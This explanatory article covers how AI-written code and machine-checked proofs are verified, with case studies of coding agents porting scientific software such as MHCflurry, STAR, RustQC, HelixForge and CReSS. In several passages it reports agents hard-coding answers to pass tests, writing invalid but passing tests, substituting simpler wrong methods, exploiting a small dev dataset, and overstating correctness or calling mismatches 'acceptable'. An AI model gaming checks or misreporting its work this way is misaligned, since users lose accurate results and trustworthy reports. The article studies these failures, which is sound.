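# Reliability of AI-generated code and formal proofs at very large scale, and the cost of checking them

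## What it means to check generated code and proofs

AI-generated code is program text that a large language model, a system trained to predict text, writes on request. The same models write formal proofs, which are mathematical arguments in a notation strict enough for a computer to check every step. Both kinds of output have become very long. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had parallel AI agents build a C compiler (a program that translates C code into processor instructions) in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long, according to *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, a 2026 essay from the team behind the Lean proof software. In the same year, individual proofs reached 13 million and 17 million lines.

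The four main ways to check generated code are running tests, comparing its results with those of an older program, reading it, and proving a theorem about it. Each method establishes something different, and each misses some incorrect programs.

### How an agent writes code

An agent is a language model that plans, edits files, runs programs, and repeats these steps until it judges a task done. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent software combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of tools, such as a command line, and sends the combined text to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user, which ends the cycle, or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. For a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the text so far, and sends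 the longer text back to the model. One user request can take hundreds of these rounds.

That closing message is generated text like the rest, so a claim such as "the function works" still needs checking. In the simplest setup that Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes, the agent stops when the model judges the task complete, and the user then checks the work by hand. A user can also set a condition in advance, such as a number of passing tests. A separate model then sends the agent back to work until the condition holds or the allowed number of attempts runs out. This is a firmer stopping point than the model's own judgment, but it is only as reliable as the condition the user sets.

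Suppose someone asks an agent for a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the same numbers in increasing order. Given 3, 1, 2, it should return 1, 2, 3. The agent writes the function, tries it a few times and reports success.

### Running tests

A test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the output. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies, Mughal and Bilal (2026) use the term *oracle* for whatever decides whether the output is correct. The oracle is usually the hard part of testing. Anyone can write down the correct output for a short list of numbers. But people often write scientific programs to find answers that nobody knows yet, or to do calculations too complex to confirm by other means, as the literature review *Testing Scientific Software* (2018) explains.

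A passing test shows only that the program gave the expected answer on that one input. If the tests use ten lists, a function that stores ten ready-made answers and returns every other list unchanged will pass them all. Programmers call this hard-coding. Anthropic's compiler contained hard-coded values that satisfied its tests, according to *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models programming tasks but withheld the tests, because a model could easily write code to fit them.

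More tests help only if their oracle is independent of the code. Suppose the sorting function wrongly drops repeated numbers, and the agent takes its expected answers from a run of that same function. The expected answer for 2, 1, 2 will then be 1, 2 instead of 1, 2, 2, and the test will pass. The missing 2 is a *silent error*, a wrong result with no crash, warning or failed test. Mughal and Bilal note that an oracle taken from the code's own output can catch later changes but not an existing bug. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), the report of a computing research workshop, warns that agents can produce large test suites that confirm wrong behaviour while raising coverage, the share of the code that the tests run.

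### Comparing with a reference implementation

Sometimes a trusted program already does the job and can act as the oracle. Programmers call it a *reference implementation*, meaning a program whose behaviour the new code should reproduce. For the sorting function, a script could generate a million random lists, run both programs on each and report any difference. Nobody has to work out the answers, so this method covers far more inputs than hand-written tests. If the script reports no differences, the two programs agree on the inputs tried.

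Comparing two programs misses any error they share. TimSort, the standard method for sorting objects in Java, had such an error for years. Tim Peters developed it for Python in 2002, and other programmers later ported it to Java. TimSort finds stretches of the list that are already in order, records their lengths and merges them. To save memory, it reserves little space for these lengths, assuming that each exceeds the sum of the next two. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017) showed how this assumption fails in *Verifying OpenJDK’s Sort Method for Generic Collections*. For example, the lengths may be 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30, with 30 newly added. The program merges 25 and 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. It then checks the last three lengths and stops merging because 80 exceeds 45 + 30. It does not check the first three, where 120 is now less than 80 + 45.

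The Java version crashed on a specially built array of 67,108,864 elements because the record needed 41 places and the program had reserved only 40. The original Python version, Android, and separate Java and Haskell versions had the same fault, so agreement between any two of them could not have ruled it out.

A program's output can also differ from the reference without being wrong. Two correct programs that sort people by age may put two thirty-year-olds in different orders, and whether that matters depends on the use. In numerical work, harmless differences usually come from rounding, so developers set a *tolerance*, the largest difference from the reference that still counts as agreement. Hoshino, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting of a 250,000+ Line Legacy Weather Simulation Code*, used an agent to adapt a weather model to graphics processors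 and allowed each value a relative difference of one part in 100,000. Of the 162 routines they converted, five showed discrepancies caused by differences in arithmetic and built-in functions between the original processors and the graphics processors. The team reported these discrepancies to the model's developers.

### Reading the code

A person who reads the sorting function will spot a table of stored answers at once, however many tests the function passes. Reading can also reveal that a program solves the wrong problem. When a reader follows the reasoning and finds no fault, the strength of that evidence depends heavily on who the reader was and how closely they read.

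Some errors look correct. One common way to sort is to split the list in the middle, sort each half and merge the results. To find the middle, the program adds the first and last positions and divides by two:

`mid = (low + high) / 2`

The line that computes `low + high` can fail on very long lists, though few readers would notice the fault. A standard integer in Java cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion. When the sum passes that limit, it wraps round to a negative number and the program fails. This can happen once a list reaches 2³⁰ elements, roughly a billion. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reports that the line had been in the Java library's binary search (a method of looking up a value in a sorted list), which Bloch himself wrote, for about nine years. It had also been in a well-known textbook, Jon Bentley's *Programming Pearls*, for two decades. The same fault affected mergesort,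 the sorting method just described. Bloch's first fix for the C language broke that language's rules on integer overflow, and it was corrected in a 2008 update after a reader pointed this out.

### Proving a theorem about the code

Bentley had also proved his program correct. His proof assumed that one line computed the average of two positions, which is true for mathematical integers but not always for computer integers. A proof of correctness applies to a program only when the program behaves as the proof assumes.

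Within that limit, a proof covers every possible input at once, which the other methods cannot do. It needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. As de Gouw and de Boer explain in an account of the TimSort work, a specification has a precondition, which the input must meet, and a postcondition, which the output must meet. The theorem is that every input meeting the precondition leads to an output meeting the postcondition.

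For sorting, an obvious postcondition is that no number in the output is larger than one that comes after it:

out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j

A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the theorem is true and the proof will go through. Requiring an output as long as the input does not repair it. The University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification*, a piece of course material, gives a program that overwrites a list of n items with the numbers 1 to n. The tutorial F*'s *Case Study*, on another sorting method, also requires the output to contain the same values as the input, and admits that this is still too weak when values repeat. Given 2, 1, 2, a function could return 1, 1, 2, which is in order, has the right length and contains the right values. The missing condition concerns how often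 each value x occurs:

count(x, out) = count(x, in) for every x

The two conditions together describe sorting, but they leave out other things a user might want, such as speed. A function that tries every possible ordering until it finds the right one meets both conditions, yet it may have to try more than two quintillion orderings to sort a list of 20 different numbers.

Attempting a proof can expose faults that other checks miss. The Java developers had responded to a report of a TimSort crash by reserving more memory. De Gouw and colleagues discovered that this had not fixed the problem when they tried to prove the program correct. They then proved that a repaired version always finishes without an uncaught error. They did not prove that its output is sorted or contains the right elements, so a function that returned its input unchanged would also meet their guarantee. Even so, the proof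 took more than two million inference steps, thousands of them done by hand.

Weak specifications are common enough to matter. Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. In a sample of the successes, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. Models also write weak specifications themselves. In one task from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests how well models write specifications, paired numbers had to have no common factor above 1. One model's specification required only that the numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6 even though both are divisible by 3.

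No proof can show that a specification matches what the user wants, because what the user wants starts out as an informal idea. *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter on proving programs correct, suggests writing the specification in two different ways and proving them equivalent. That builds confidence, but both versions could still leave out the same requirement.

People usually write long machine-checked proofs in a *proof assistant*, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that checks proofs written in a formal language. Only a small part of the program, the *kernel*, accepts or rejects each proof. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* puts the size of such a kernel at a few thousand lines, short enough for people to audit in full, which is why they can rely on a proof of any length without reading it. The kernel checks that the proof establishes the *formal statement*,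 the theorem as someone wrote it in the proof assistant's language. This statement may differ from the theorem the author had in mind, in mathematics as much as in programming.

### Verification and validation

Engineers have long distinguished *verification*, checking whether the code does what someone specified, from *validation*, checking whether that was the right thing to specify. The blog post *the difference between verification and validation* (2010) gives the usual wording, from guidance its author drafted for NASA in the 1990s: verification is building the system right, and validation is building the right system. For simulations, NAFEMS's *Verification and Validation* defines verification as solving the equations right and validation as solving the right equations, and ties validation to agreement with physical evidence.

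The sorting function can be correct and still lead to a wrong result. Suppose a researcher uses it to find the median of a set of temperatures, and the data file records each missing reading as −999. The function correctly puts those entries first. It passes every test, its output matches the reference, and a proof that the list is in order is sound. But the median is too low because the calculation includes the −999 entries, and only someone who knows the data is likely to notice.

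Usage varies between fields. Hoshino and colleagues use "validation" for judging whether the numerical differences between their converted weather model and reference values from the existing model are acceptable. That is a sensible standard for a conversion. The converted model inherits whatever confidence years of comparison with real weather have justified in the old one, along with any errors the old one still contains.

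### Cheap writing and slow reading

Computers can run more tests, compare more outputs and check longer proofs as the amount of generated text grows. People still have to decide what counts as correct and read whatever machine checks don't cover. Agents wrote Anthropic's 100,000-line compiler in two weeks. At an assumed pace of 200 lines an hour, one person would need 500 hours, or about twelve working weeks, to read it.

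For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large company where AI tools are widely used. Among those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with code review had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. More reported an increase than a decrease in changes too large to review well (60% against 13%) and in reviews less thorough than they wanted (47% against 19%).

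Much agent-written code may never be read by a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the changes that agents proposed in a large sample from popular open-source projects, though some maintainers may have looked without leaving a comment. Of the changes with a recorded review, more than half were reviewed only by other agents.

Unreviewed code is not necessarily bad. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of five coding agents, found that their changes to popular projects showed signs of security weakness no more often than human changes did, though it still identified human attention as the scarce resource. Using AI to review code has not clearly eased the shortage of attention. Most developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues said it made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it reported slightly more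 trouble keeping up than those who did not, perhaps because developers with the most to read were most likely to use it.

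## How coding agents fail in mature scientific software

Much scientific software was hard to check before agents wrote any of it. Small academic teams often write a program for a single paper, and other laboratories then depend on it for years. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (O'Brien, 2025) cites estimates that around half of the scientists who program have had no formal training in it, and notes that even experienced ones test their code unevenly, if at all. Many published programs do not run on another computer. Trisovic and colleagues (2022) ran more than 9,000 scripts in the statistics language R. On the first run 74% failed, and more than half of all the scripts still failed after automated clean-up.

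Errors in programs that run have overturned published results, whereas a script that fails to run mostly wastes time. In 2023 Gihawi and colleagues reported that major errors in data analysis invalidated findings about the microbes in cancers. Kyriacou and colleagues (2020) traced a failure to replicate rhythms in fruit-fly song partly to a computational error. Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues cite both papers in *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* as examples of software and analysis errors that changed scientific conclusions.

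Users also rely on undocumented behaviour. For example, hundreds of organisations feed the output of the same quality-control programs into their own checking systems, so renaming a column in that output can cause problems in those systems. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), a summary of the work by Li and colleagues, notes that translating the source code alone cannot reproduce such conventions.

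### The field report and its limits

Li and colleagues collected accounts of eight projects in which researchers used coding agents on scientific software, mostly in biology. The work ranged from updating a build system to rewriting whole programs in another language. Each team described its goal, how it checked the result and what went wrong.

The report is a weak guide to how often agents fail. OpenAI, which sells the Codex agent, gathered the accounts after the teams had finished their projects, so abandoned attempts appear only in passing. Li and colleagues checked the accounts for consistency but did not reproduce every benchmark or confirm every result. The descriptions of failures are probably more reliable than the success figures, since the teams had little reason to invent defects in their own software. Some teams also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2, and several stronger models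 have appeared since.

### Different defaults in MHCflurry

MHCflurry is a neural network that predicts which protein fragments a cell will display on its surface, where the immune system's T cells can detect them. Its uses include designing personalised cancer vaccines. The software depended on an ageing version of TensorFlow, a library for building neural networks. Between late January and mid-March 2026, its developers had two agents, Claude Code and Codex, move it to PyTorch, another such library. The agents took turns writing and reviewing, and changed nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files.

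The new network looked the same as the old one but gave slightly different predictions, partly because of the libraries' default settings. A convolution, a common operation in neural networks, slides a small window along the input. At the edge, part of the window extends past the input, and the library fills the gap using its default method unless the code specifies another. If two libraries have different defaults, the same design can produce different numbers without a crash or warning. Other differences came from operations that the two libraries compute differently and from mistakes in copying the network's specification.

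The developers detected the differences by comparing the two versions' predictions on 315 combinations of protein fragment and immune-gene variant. They loaded the old network's trained weights, the numbers it had learned from data, into the new version unchanged, so any disagreement had to come from the code rather than from retraining. The final version agreed with the old one within a small tolerance on every quantity it predicts. This is good evidence against a wrong default, which would affect a large share of predictions, but weaker evidence about code that runs only for unusual inputs.

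Having two agents helped because each caught errors the other missed. But the reviews also led the agents to add unnecessary code, which introduced new bugs, and the developers still had to do a lot of questioning and checking. In 2025, one of the developers, Sergey Feldman, had spent a week on an earlier attempt with older models, moved only one component, and given up. He now thinks the job was practically impossible before Claude Opus 4.5. The developers released the finished version as MHCflurry 2.2.0 and say users have adopted it smoothly.

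### Layered bugs in rustar-aligner

RNA sequencing machines produce millions of short sequences called reads. An aligner works out where in the genome each read came from. STAR, one of the most widely used aligners, has more than 20,000 lines of C and C++ and no longer has an active maintainer. James Ferguson of the Garvan Institute in Australia and several colleagues used Claude Code to write a replacement in Rust, called rustar-aligner. They wanted it to accept the same commands as STAR and give nearly identical output.

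In one recurring error, the agent wrote `>=` (greater than or equal to) where STAR has `>` (greater than). The two conditions give different results only when the compared values are equal, so the error affected few reads and was very hard to notice in the output.

The agent also copied the wrong parts of STAR. The source code contains blocks that the compiler includes only in the long-read version. The agent repeatedly based decisions on these blocks, although the team wanted to reproduce the short-read version, which never runs them.

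Agreement with STAR then stalled at around 90%. The remaining bugs were layered, so correcting any one of them made the test results worse, and the agent kept undoing its corrections. This can happen when errors cancel out. If one bug shifts a read's position one place to the right and another shifts it one place to the left, the position is correct, and fixing only one of the bugs makes it wrong.

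The team got past the stall by letting the agent edit STAR as well. The agent added debugging output and followed individual reads through both programs to the point where the two diverged, which let it find and fix the bugs one at a time. The team let the test results get worse for a while because they trusted the tracing more. Tracing also largely solved the problem of the inactive code. When the agent edited a block that STAR never runs, the output stayed the same, so the agent looked elsewhere.

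Li and colleagues report that, on 10,000 yeast reads, the two programs now agree for 99.815% in single-end data, where the machine reads each fragment from one end, and 99.883% in paired-end data, where it reads both ends. These figures exclude cases where several positions score equally well and STAR picks one at random. Yeast is a fairly easy test because few of its genes contain introns, stretches that cells cut out of the RNA, and reads that span introns are among the harder ones for an aligner to place.

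The comparison also covered only five properties of each read's alignment, such as its position. Further errors appeared when the team ran rustar-aligner inside nf-core/rnaseq, a widely used series of programs for processing RNA data:

- The quality scores for the letters in each read were 33 too high, which doubled the reported average. Text formats add 33 to each score so that it can be stored as a printable character, but the binary format that aligners write does not.
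- Some information about paired reads was missing, which made a later program's estimates of gene activity less accurate.
- The counts of unmapped reads were in the wrong categories.

The first two errors would have reached other programs as ordinary-looking data. The comparison could not reveal the wrong quality scores because quality was not one of the five properties it covered.

### Invalid tests and misjudged plots

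Ferguson also used Claude Code to build svb, a library that compresses the raw signal from a type of DNA sequencer. The agent repeatedly replaced the required method with a simpler, incorrect one. It also wrote plausible-looking tests that passed but were not valid. Ferguson caught the substitutions by reading the code after each round of changes.

Compression code can pass a test that compresses numbers, decompresses them and checks that they match the originals, yet still produce files that no other program can read. This can happen when the compressor and decompressor have matching faults. Ferguson's final checks could catch such faults because they passed data back and forth between svb and an established library for the same format, and also used existing sequencing files. In benchmarks, svb was 1.7 to 2.9 times as fast as that library.

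The agent also misjudged how fast the code could run. It maintained that the code had reached the processor's limit, but Ferguson kept trying alternatives and found a way to do three steps in one pass through memory, which made that part of the work about 1.5 times as fast.

A third project, kuva, draws scientific plots. Ferguson wrote the first 11 plot types by hand and used agents to expand the library to more than 60. The agents would declare a plot correct even when labels overlapped, an axis was wrong or an element was upside down. Automated tests could check the numbers behind a plot but not whether a person could read it. Ferguson therefore made every test draw a plot, and looks through more than 900 of them before each release. Ferguson concluded at the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 that no model could do this job well, and newer models may be better at it.

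OpenAI reports that agents across the eight projects often expressed confidence in work that contained clear errors. In seven of the eight, people decided whether the work was finished.

### Known differences that the agent accepted in RustQC

RustQC replaces 15 quality-control programs that the nf-core/rnaseq pipeline runs after alignment. Philip Ewels, who first wrote the pipeline in 2016, had an agent combine their functions into one program. Each of the original programs reads the same large file at least once, and some read it several times. RustQC reads it once for all of them. On a dataset of 186 million sequencing reads, the original programs took a total of 15 hours and 34 minutes. RustQC took just under 15 minutes, more than 60 times faster, and cut the data moved to and from disk from 2.5 to 0.1 terabytes. The time saved in practice may be smaller, because the 15-hour total adds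 up the running times of programs that a pipeline can run in parallel.

Crashes were rare, and most of the errors were small differences in numbers or formatting that the agent had usually detected. Ewels had asked for output that matched the originals, but the agent drifted from that instruction as it tried to finish, and described the differences as "scientifically valid" or "acceptable".

Some of those differences may well have been harmless, but a laboratory that compares this year's samples with last year's needs the two sets of figures to be comparable. The agent could not determine whether a difference mattered to people who use the output in ways the code does not record. It also tended to return a wrong answer silently when asked for something the program did not support, and Ewels had to press it to produce an error message instead.

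Ewels checked RustQC without reading its code line by line, mainly by running the whole pipeline twice, once with the original programs and once with RustQC, and comparing every value, column, heading and file name. Small test files were not enough because many unusual cases appeared only in real datasets of realistic size, from several organisms and laboratory methods. The agent had produced a first version within days, but matching the originals took another month. According to Li and colleagues, the final output was numerically equivalent.

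### Skipped cases and a faulty audit in HelixForge

Programs that look for mutations in DNA need test data with known answers. One way to make such data is to insert mutations at chosen places in real sequencing reads. The standard tool, BamSurgeon, runs several other programs for each mutation and is slow. The company MinosAI used OpenAI's agents to build a faster version, HelixForge, that runs on graphics processors.

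BamSurgeon had faults of its own, so the team did not aim to match it exactly. It realigns each read after editing, which left a recognisable pattern in nearly every edited read. A mutation-finding program could learn to detect that pattern instead of the mutation. They first had the agents find and repair weaknesses in the BamSurgeon workflow, then used the improved version as a reference for the new program.

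Agents tended to skip difficult cases unless the instructions named them. Early versions of HelixForge did not fully handle overlapping insertions and deletions. Suppose one edit adds three letters to a read and a second edit should change the tenth letter of the original. That letter may now be the thirteenth, and a program that overlooks this will change the wrong one. The resulting genomes looked plausible but were incorrect. O'Brien interviewed 14 researchers in 2024 and found that they most commonly checked generated code by running it and looking at the output, which would probably miss such an error. The HelixForge team made the program stop with an error whenever it could not make an edit safely.

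In another case, agents changed correct GPU code because of a faulty check. A real mutation should normally appear in reads from both strands of DNA, and an early audit reported an imbalance between the strands. The audit itself caused the imbalance by sampling only part of the data. An agent that works until its checks pass can damage correct code if a check is faulty, so people need to examine a failed test before treating it as a bug report, especially when agents helped write the test.

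The team's most useful tool was a direct comparison of both programs using the same donor genome, mutations and random seeds (the starting values that determine a program's random choices). In this test, which covered one donor and about 0.3% of a human genome, HelixForge was about 60 times faster overall and cut the average error in mutation frequency from 0.076 to 0.034. HelixForge's source code is private, but outsiders can test the program through a hosted service.

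### Changes with a clear target

Agents needed the least help where they could compare new output with old output exactly. An OpenAI researcher asked GPT-5.2, and later GPT-5.6, to speed up HI.SIM, a program that simulates DNA sequencing reads. Nobody intervened after the initial instructions. The models removed repeated calculations and combined many small file writes into fewer large ones, which cut running time by 31% over four test workloads and kept the output byte-for-byte identical.

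The agent chose those workloads and wrote the checks itself, as the agent did for svb. But here the original HI.SIM supplied the correct output, so the agent could not make a wrong result pass by writing a lenient test. It could still have missed a type of input on which the two versions differ.

A coding agent has more room for shortcuts when its work is measured less directly. Hifiasm, which assembles complete genomes from sequencing reads, has about 178,000 lines of code. When Suyash Shringarpure of OpenAI first asked a model to speed it up, some of the model's proposals exploited the small dataset used for development, such as doing fewer rounds of error correction or fixing the size of data structures to suit that dataset. Shringarpure then gave more detailed instructions and tested candidates on data the model had not used. Li and colleagues report that the best version was 25% faster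 on simulated reads and 15% faster on real human reads.

The project on the statistics package bayesm raised a different difficulty, because its output is random and two correct runs do not match.

### Success rates on scientific tasks

The eight projects give no failure rate, but benchmarks provide one for tasks with a known answer. Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, released in August 2026, has 70 tasks that researchers drew from their own work, including data analysis, simulation and mathematical proof. The Terminal-Bench team gives each agent three attempts at every task and grades the results with automatic tests. The best agent at release, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, completed 30.0%.

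Newer models have more than doubled that. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, completes 68.1% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, completes 63.3%. GPT-6 Astra does better in the mathematical sciences (80.4%) than in the life sciences (59.6%), the field of most projects described above. These scores do not carry over to everyday scientific programming, because the organisers rejected tasks that leading models could already solve easily. They also depend on the test set-up. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% in Anthropic's own testing, according to the software company Vellum, but 40% on the leaderboard.

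BixBench3 is closer to a full research project. It gives an agent the raw data from a published biology study and a general plan of analysis, then compares the agent's results with the published ones. There are 20 studies and 138 results to reproduce. Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Argon first, with an average score of 0.523 in October 2026, meaning that it reproduced about half of the results. Progress on this benchmark has been much slower:

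| Model | Release date | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | BixBench3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 22.4% | 0.480 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 30.0% | 0.406 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 40.0% | 0.515 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 68.1% | 0.492 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 63.3% | 0.502 |

Strict grading may explain part of the gap. Koch (2026) points out in *BixBench3* that an agent can lose marks for a scientifically valid analysis that differs from the published one, and that the published results may contain errors. Some of the missing half may therefore depend on choices the original researchers never recorded, in which case better models will not recover all of it.

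Other failures in BixBench3 were clearly the agents' fault. Koch had a separate language model review the runs of the first 13 models tested. The weakest runs were about twice as likely as the average run to stop early or get stuck repeating the same step, and they more often contained made-up or placeholder data. Among the 65 best runs, only one stopped early and none got stuck. Their remaining errors were almost always in analyses that ran to the end, so a user would have less reason to suspect a problem.

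## Comparing rewritten code with the original

Most of the projects above used the original program as the oracle, which requires a rule for how closely the new program's output must match the original's. The strictest rule requires identical files. Looser rules allow each number to differ slightly, or compare only a few quantities calculated from the output. A looser rule accepts more programs that differ harmlessly from the original, but also more that are wrong.

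### Identical output

Under the strictest rule, any difference between two files is a failure. A standard utility compares them byte by byte, so nobody has to judge which differences matter. The models that sped up the DNA read simulator HI.SIM worked under this rule.

HI.SIM suits the rule because its output is mostly DNA letters, which a tiny rounding difference inside the program usually doesn't change. The program also makes random choices, and the files can match only if both versions make the same ones. A match is therefore strong evidence that the two versions behave the same way on the inputs tried. The four inputs Li and colleagues list are two artificial genomes and the genomes of the bacterium *E. coli* and baker's yeast. All four runs simulated reads averaging 15,000 letters with an error rate of 1%, so the result is weaker evidence about very different kinds of read.

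### Rounding on parallel hardware

Programs that calculate with decimals are harder to match exactly. A computer keeps a fixed number of significant digits, about 7 in single precision and 16 in double precision, and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In single precision, the numbers a computer can store near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding 3 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but subtracting first and then adding 3 gives 3.

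A graphics processor (GPU) is fast because it runs thousands of calculations at once. An ordinary processor might add a million numbers one after another, whereas a GPU adds groups of them side by side and then combines the subtotals, which changes the order of the additions. The two may also use slightly different methods for functions such as logarithms. Some compilers also fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice.

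A mismatch after a move to parallel hardware can therefore come from either a bug or rounding. *ASCEND* (Liu, Herath and Petersen, 2026) describes a system that lets an AI agent run scientific jobs on shared computers. In one project, the agent took r.avaflow, a 12,693-line program that simulates avalanches and similar flows, and spread its work over several processor cores. The team decided in advance that the parallel version must match the ordinary one bit for bit. To achieve this, the agent used only parallel operations whose result does not depend on order, such as finding a maximum. The team also gave up a compiler setting that made the program about 27% faster, because it fused multiplications and additions, which can change the rounding.

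The outputs still differed, and investigating the differences uncovered two bugs in the original program. The differences had looked like rounding noise, but nothing in the new code could have reordered the arithmetic. In one bug, the program used two variables before giving them a value, so they contained whatever was already in memory. It then multiplied them by zero, which usually hid the mistake. When the memory held an infinite value, however, the multiplication produced NaN ("not a number"), which spread to a cell of the simulated terrain, and a later safeguard silently set that cell to zero. In the version compiled for speed, cells at the front of the flow vanished at every step. After two simulated minutes, 13% fewer cells were wet, and after thirty, the depth was wrong by up to 33 metres.

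Both programs had this error, but the comparison still exposed it because leftover memory contents can vary from one build to another. The choice of input also mattered, since the faulty original and the repaired program gave identical output on the coarse test case that the team used for timing. The parallel version cut a twelve-hour run to about two hours. Liu and colleagues did not keep the agent's transcripts, so it is unclear how much of the diagnosis came from the agent and how much from the supervising author.

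### Tolerances in the CReSS weather model

The CReSS weather model, which Hoshino and colleagues moved to GPUs with an agent's help, has about 260,000 lines of Fortran code. Its developers have compared it with real weather since 1998. Most of its work happens in 387 computational loops, which programmers in this field call kernels. (These have nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant.) The team converted and checked the 162 kernels that run in one typhoon simulation, as follows:

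1. They ran the original model on a real typhoon over the western Pacific in September 2022. The run covered 30 simulated minutes in 360 time steps, on a grid of about 100 million points.
2. The last time each kernel ran, the model saved the kernel's inputs and outputs to disk, which programmers call dumping. By then the simulated storm had evolved for half an hour, so the saved values included conditions that made-up inputs might not reproduce.
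3. The agent copied each kernel into a small program that read the saved inputs, and the team ran it on an ordinary processor. If the output did not match the saved output, the agent had extracted the kernel or its data wrongly.
4. The agent then wrote a GPU version, and the team compared each value it produced with the same saved output.

The third step made failures in the fourth easier to interpret, because once the extracted kernel matched the original on the CPU, any new disagreement had to come from the GPU version or the GPU's arithmetic.

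For each value, the team calculated a relative error:

error = |new − reference| / max(|reference|, 10⁻²⁰)

A kernel passed if its largest error was at most 10⁻⁵, or one part in 100,000. The floor of 10⁻²⁰ prevents division by zero. For example, if a temperature is 233.16002 kelvins in the original and 233.16000 on the GPU, the difference is 0.00002. Dividing that by 233.16002 gives an error of about 8.6 × 10⁻⁸, less than a hundredth of the tolerance.

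In one kernel, the reference value was exactly zero and the GPU gave a value 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ away from it. The floor then became the divisor, and the error was

1.9 × 10⁻⁸ / 10⁻²⁰ = 1.9 × 10¹²

A negligible difference therefore fails the check by an enormous margin. With such a small floor, a value fails if it differs from an exact zero by more than 10⁻²⁵. One remedy is to accept a value if either its relative or its absolute error is small. But an absolute limit of 10⁻¹², for example, would accept even a 100% error in a quantity whose normal size is 10⁻¹³.

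Four other kernels exceeded the tolerance, each at a single value. In three of them, a tiny difference changed which branch the code took. One of these, the source of the two temperatures in the example above, applies a heat correction when the temperature is at or below 233.16 kelvins, about −40 °C. In the original, the temperature was just above this threshold, so the code skipped the correction. In the GPU version, it was exactly at the threshold, so the code applied it. In the fourth kernel, functions such as logarithms gave slightly different results on the two processors, and subtracting nearly equal numbers magnified the difference.

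Hoshino and colleagues found no mistake in the GPU code for these five kernels, and the model's developers judged the differences acceptable for this simulation. The formula could only select the values that needed attention, so someone who knew the physics had to decide whether it mattered that one grid point received a heat correction.

The team then put the converted kernels back into the full model and ran all 360 steps. They compared the highest and lowest pressure disturbances with the developers' reference values, allowing a relative error of 10⁻⁴. The errors were 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ and 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the model passed. However, this test reduces 100 million grid points to two values and would miss an error that didn't change the pressure extremes. Most of the evidence that the conversion is correct therefore comes from the kernel tests.

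Building those tests required more than 2,000 insertions into the original code to save the right data, and even a 99% success rate would have left about 20 of them wrong. Each new attempt took another hour of simulation. The agents (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) often fixed only the insertion that had just failed and reran the job, leaving similar faults elsewhere. Extracting the kernels and checking the copies on an ordinary processor took more than half of the development time. The converted model ran about five times as fast as the original did on a 72-core processor.

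### Agreement on chosen quantities

For some programs, even a tolerance on every value is too strict. The genome assembler hifiasm joins millions of overlapping DNA reads into long sequences, and two good assemblies can differ in many small ways. For the project to speed up hifiasm, Suyash Shringarpure used the order of the reads as a proxy for quality. In artificial data, the true position of every read is known, so a script can score how well an assembly orders them. The score left out reads that lie entirely within another read. Shringarpure discarded any version of the faster program whose score differed from the original's by more than 10⁻¹².

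This check is less strict than its tiny tolerance suggests, because it measures order and does not directly test whether the letters in the assembled sequence are right. This matters because one shortcut the model had proposed was to do fewer rounds of error correction. Real human reads come without known positions, so for those Shringarpure compared the number of overlaps between reads. The totals differed by 43 out of 10.77 million, or about four in a million. This is reassuring, though a total can stay almost the same when some overlaps are replaced by others.

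Weather and climate models also need a looser comparison because they are chaotic. A rounding difference in the first step grows until two correct runs show different weather. Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro (2026) dealt with this in *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent*. They used Claude Code to translate the atmospheric model NICAM from about 140,000 lines of Fortran into 35,000 lines of C++ that run on GPUs from two manufacturers.

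To compare the finished models, the team ran each one 100 times for ten simulated days. Each run started from temperatures altered at random by at most 10⁻¹⁰ kelvins. The original's runs then differed from one another, which showed how much variation to expect from chaos alone. For 59 quantities, such as global averages and energy totals, the team expressed each result from the translated model as a score:

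z = (result − mean of the original's runs) / standard deviation of the original's runs

A score of 2 means the result is two standard deviations above the original's average. They scored each of the original's runs against its other 99 in the same way. In both models, 95.3% of the 5,900 scores were between −2 and 2, so the translated model stayed within the original's variation about as often as the original did. As with the pressure test for CReSS, the scores are based on totals and averages over the whole planet, so an error confined to a small region could go undetected.

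### Errors that the comparisons missed

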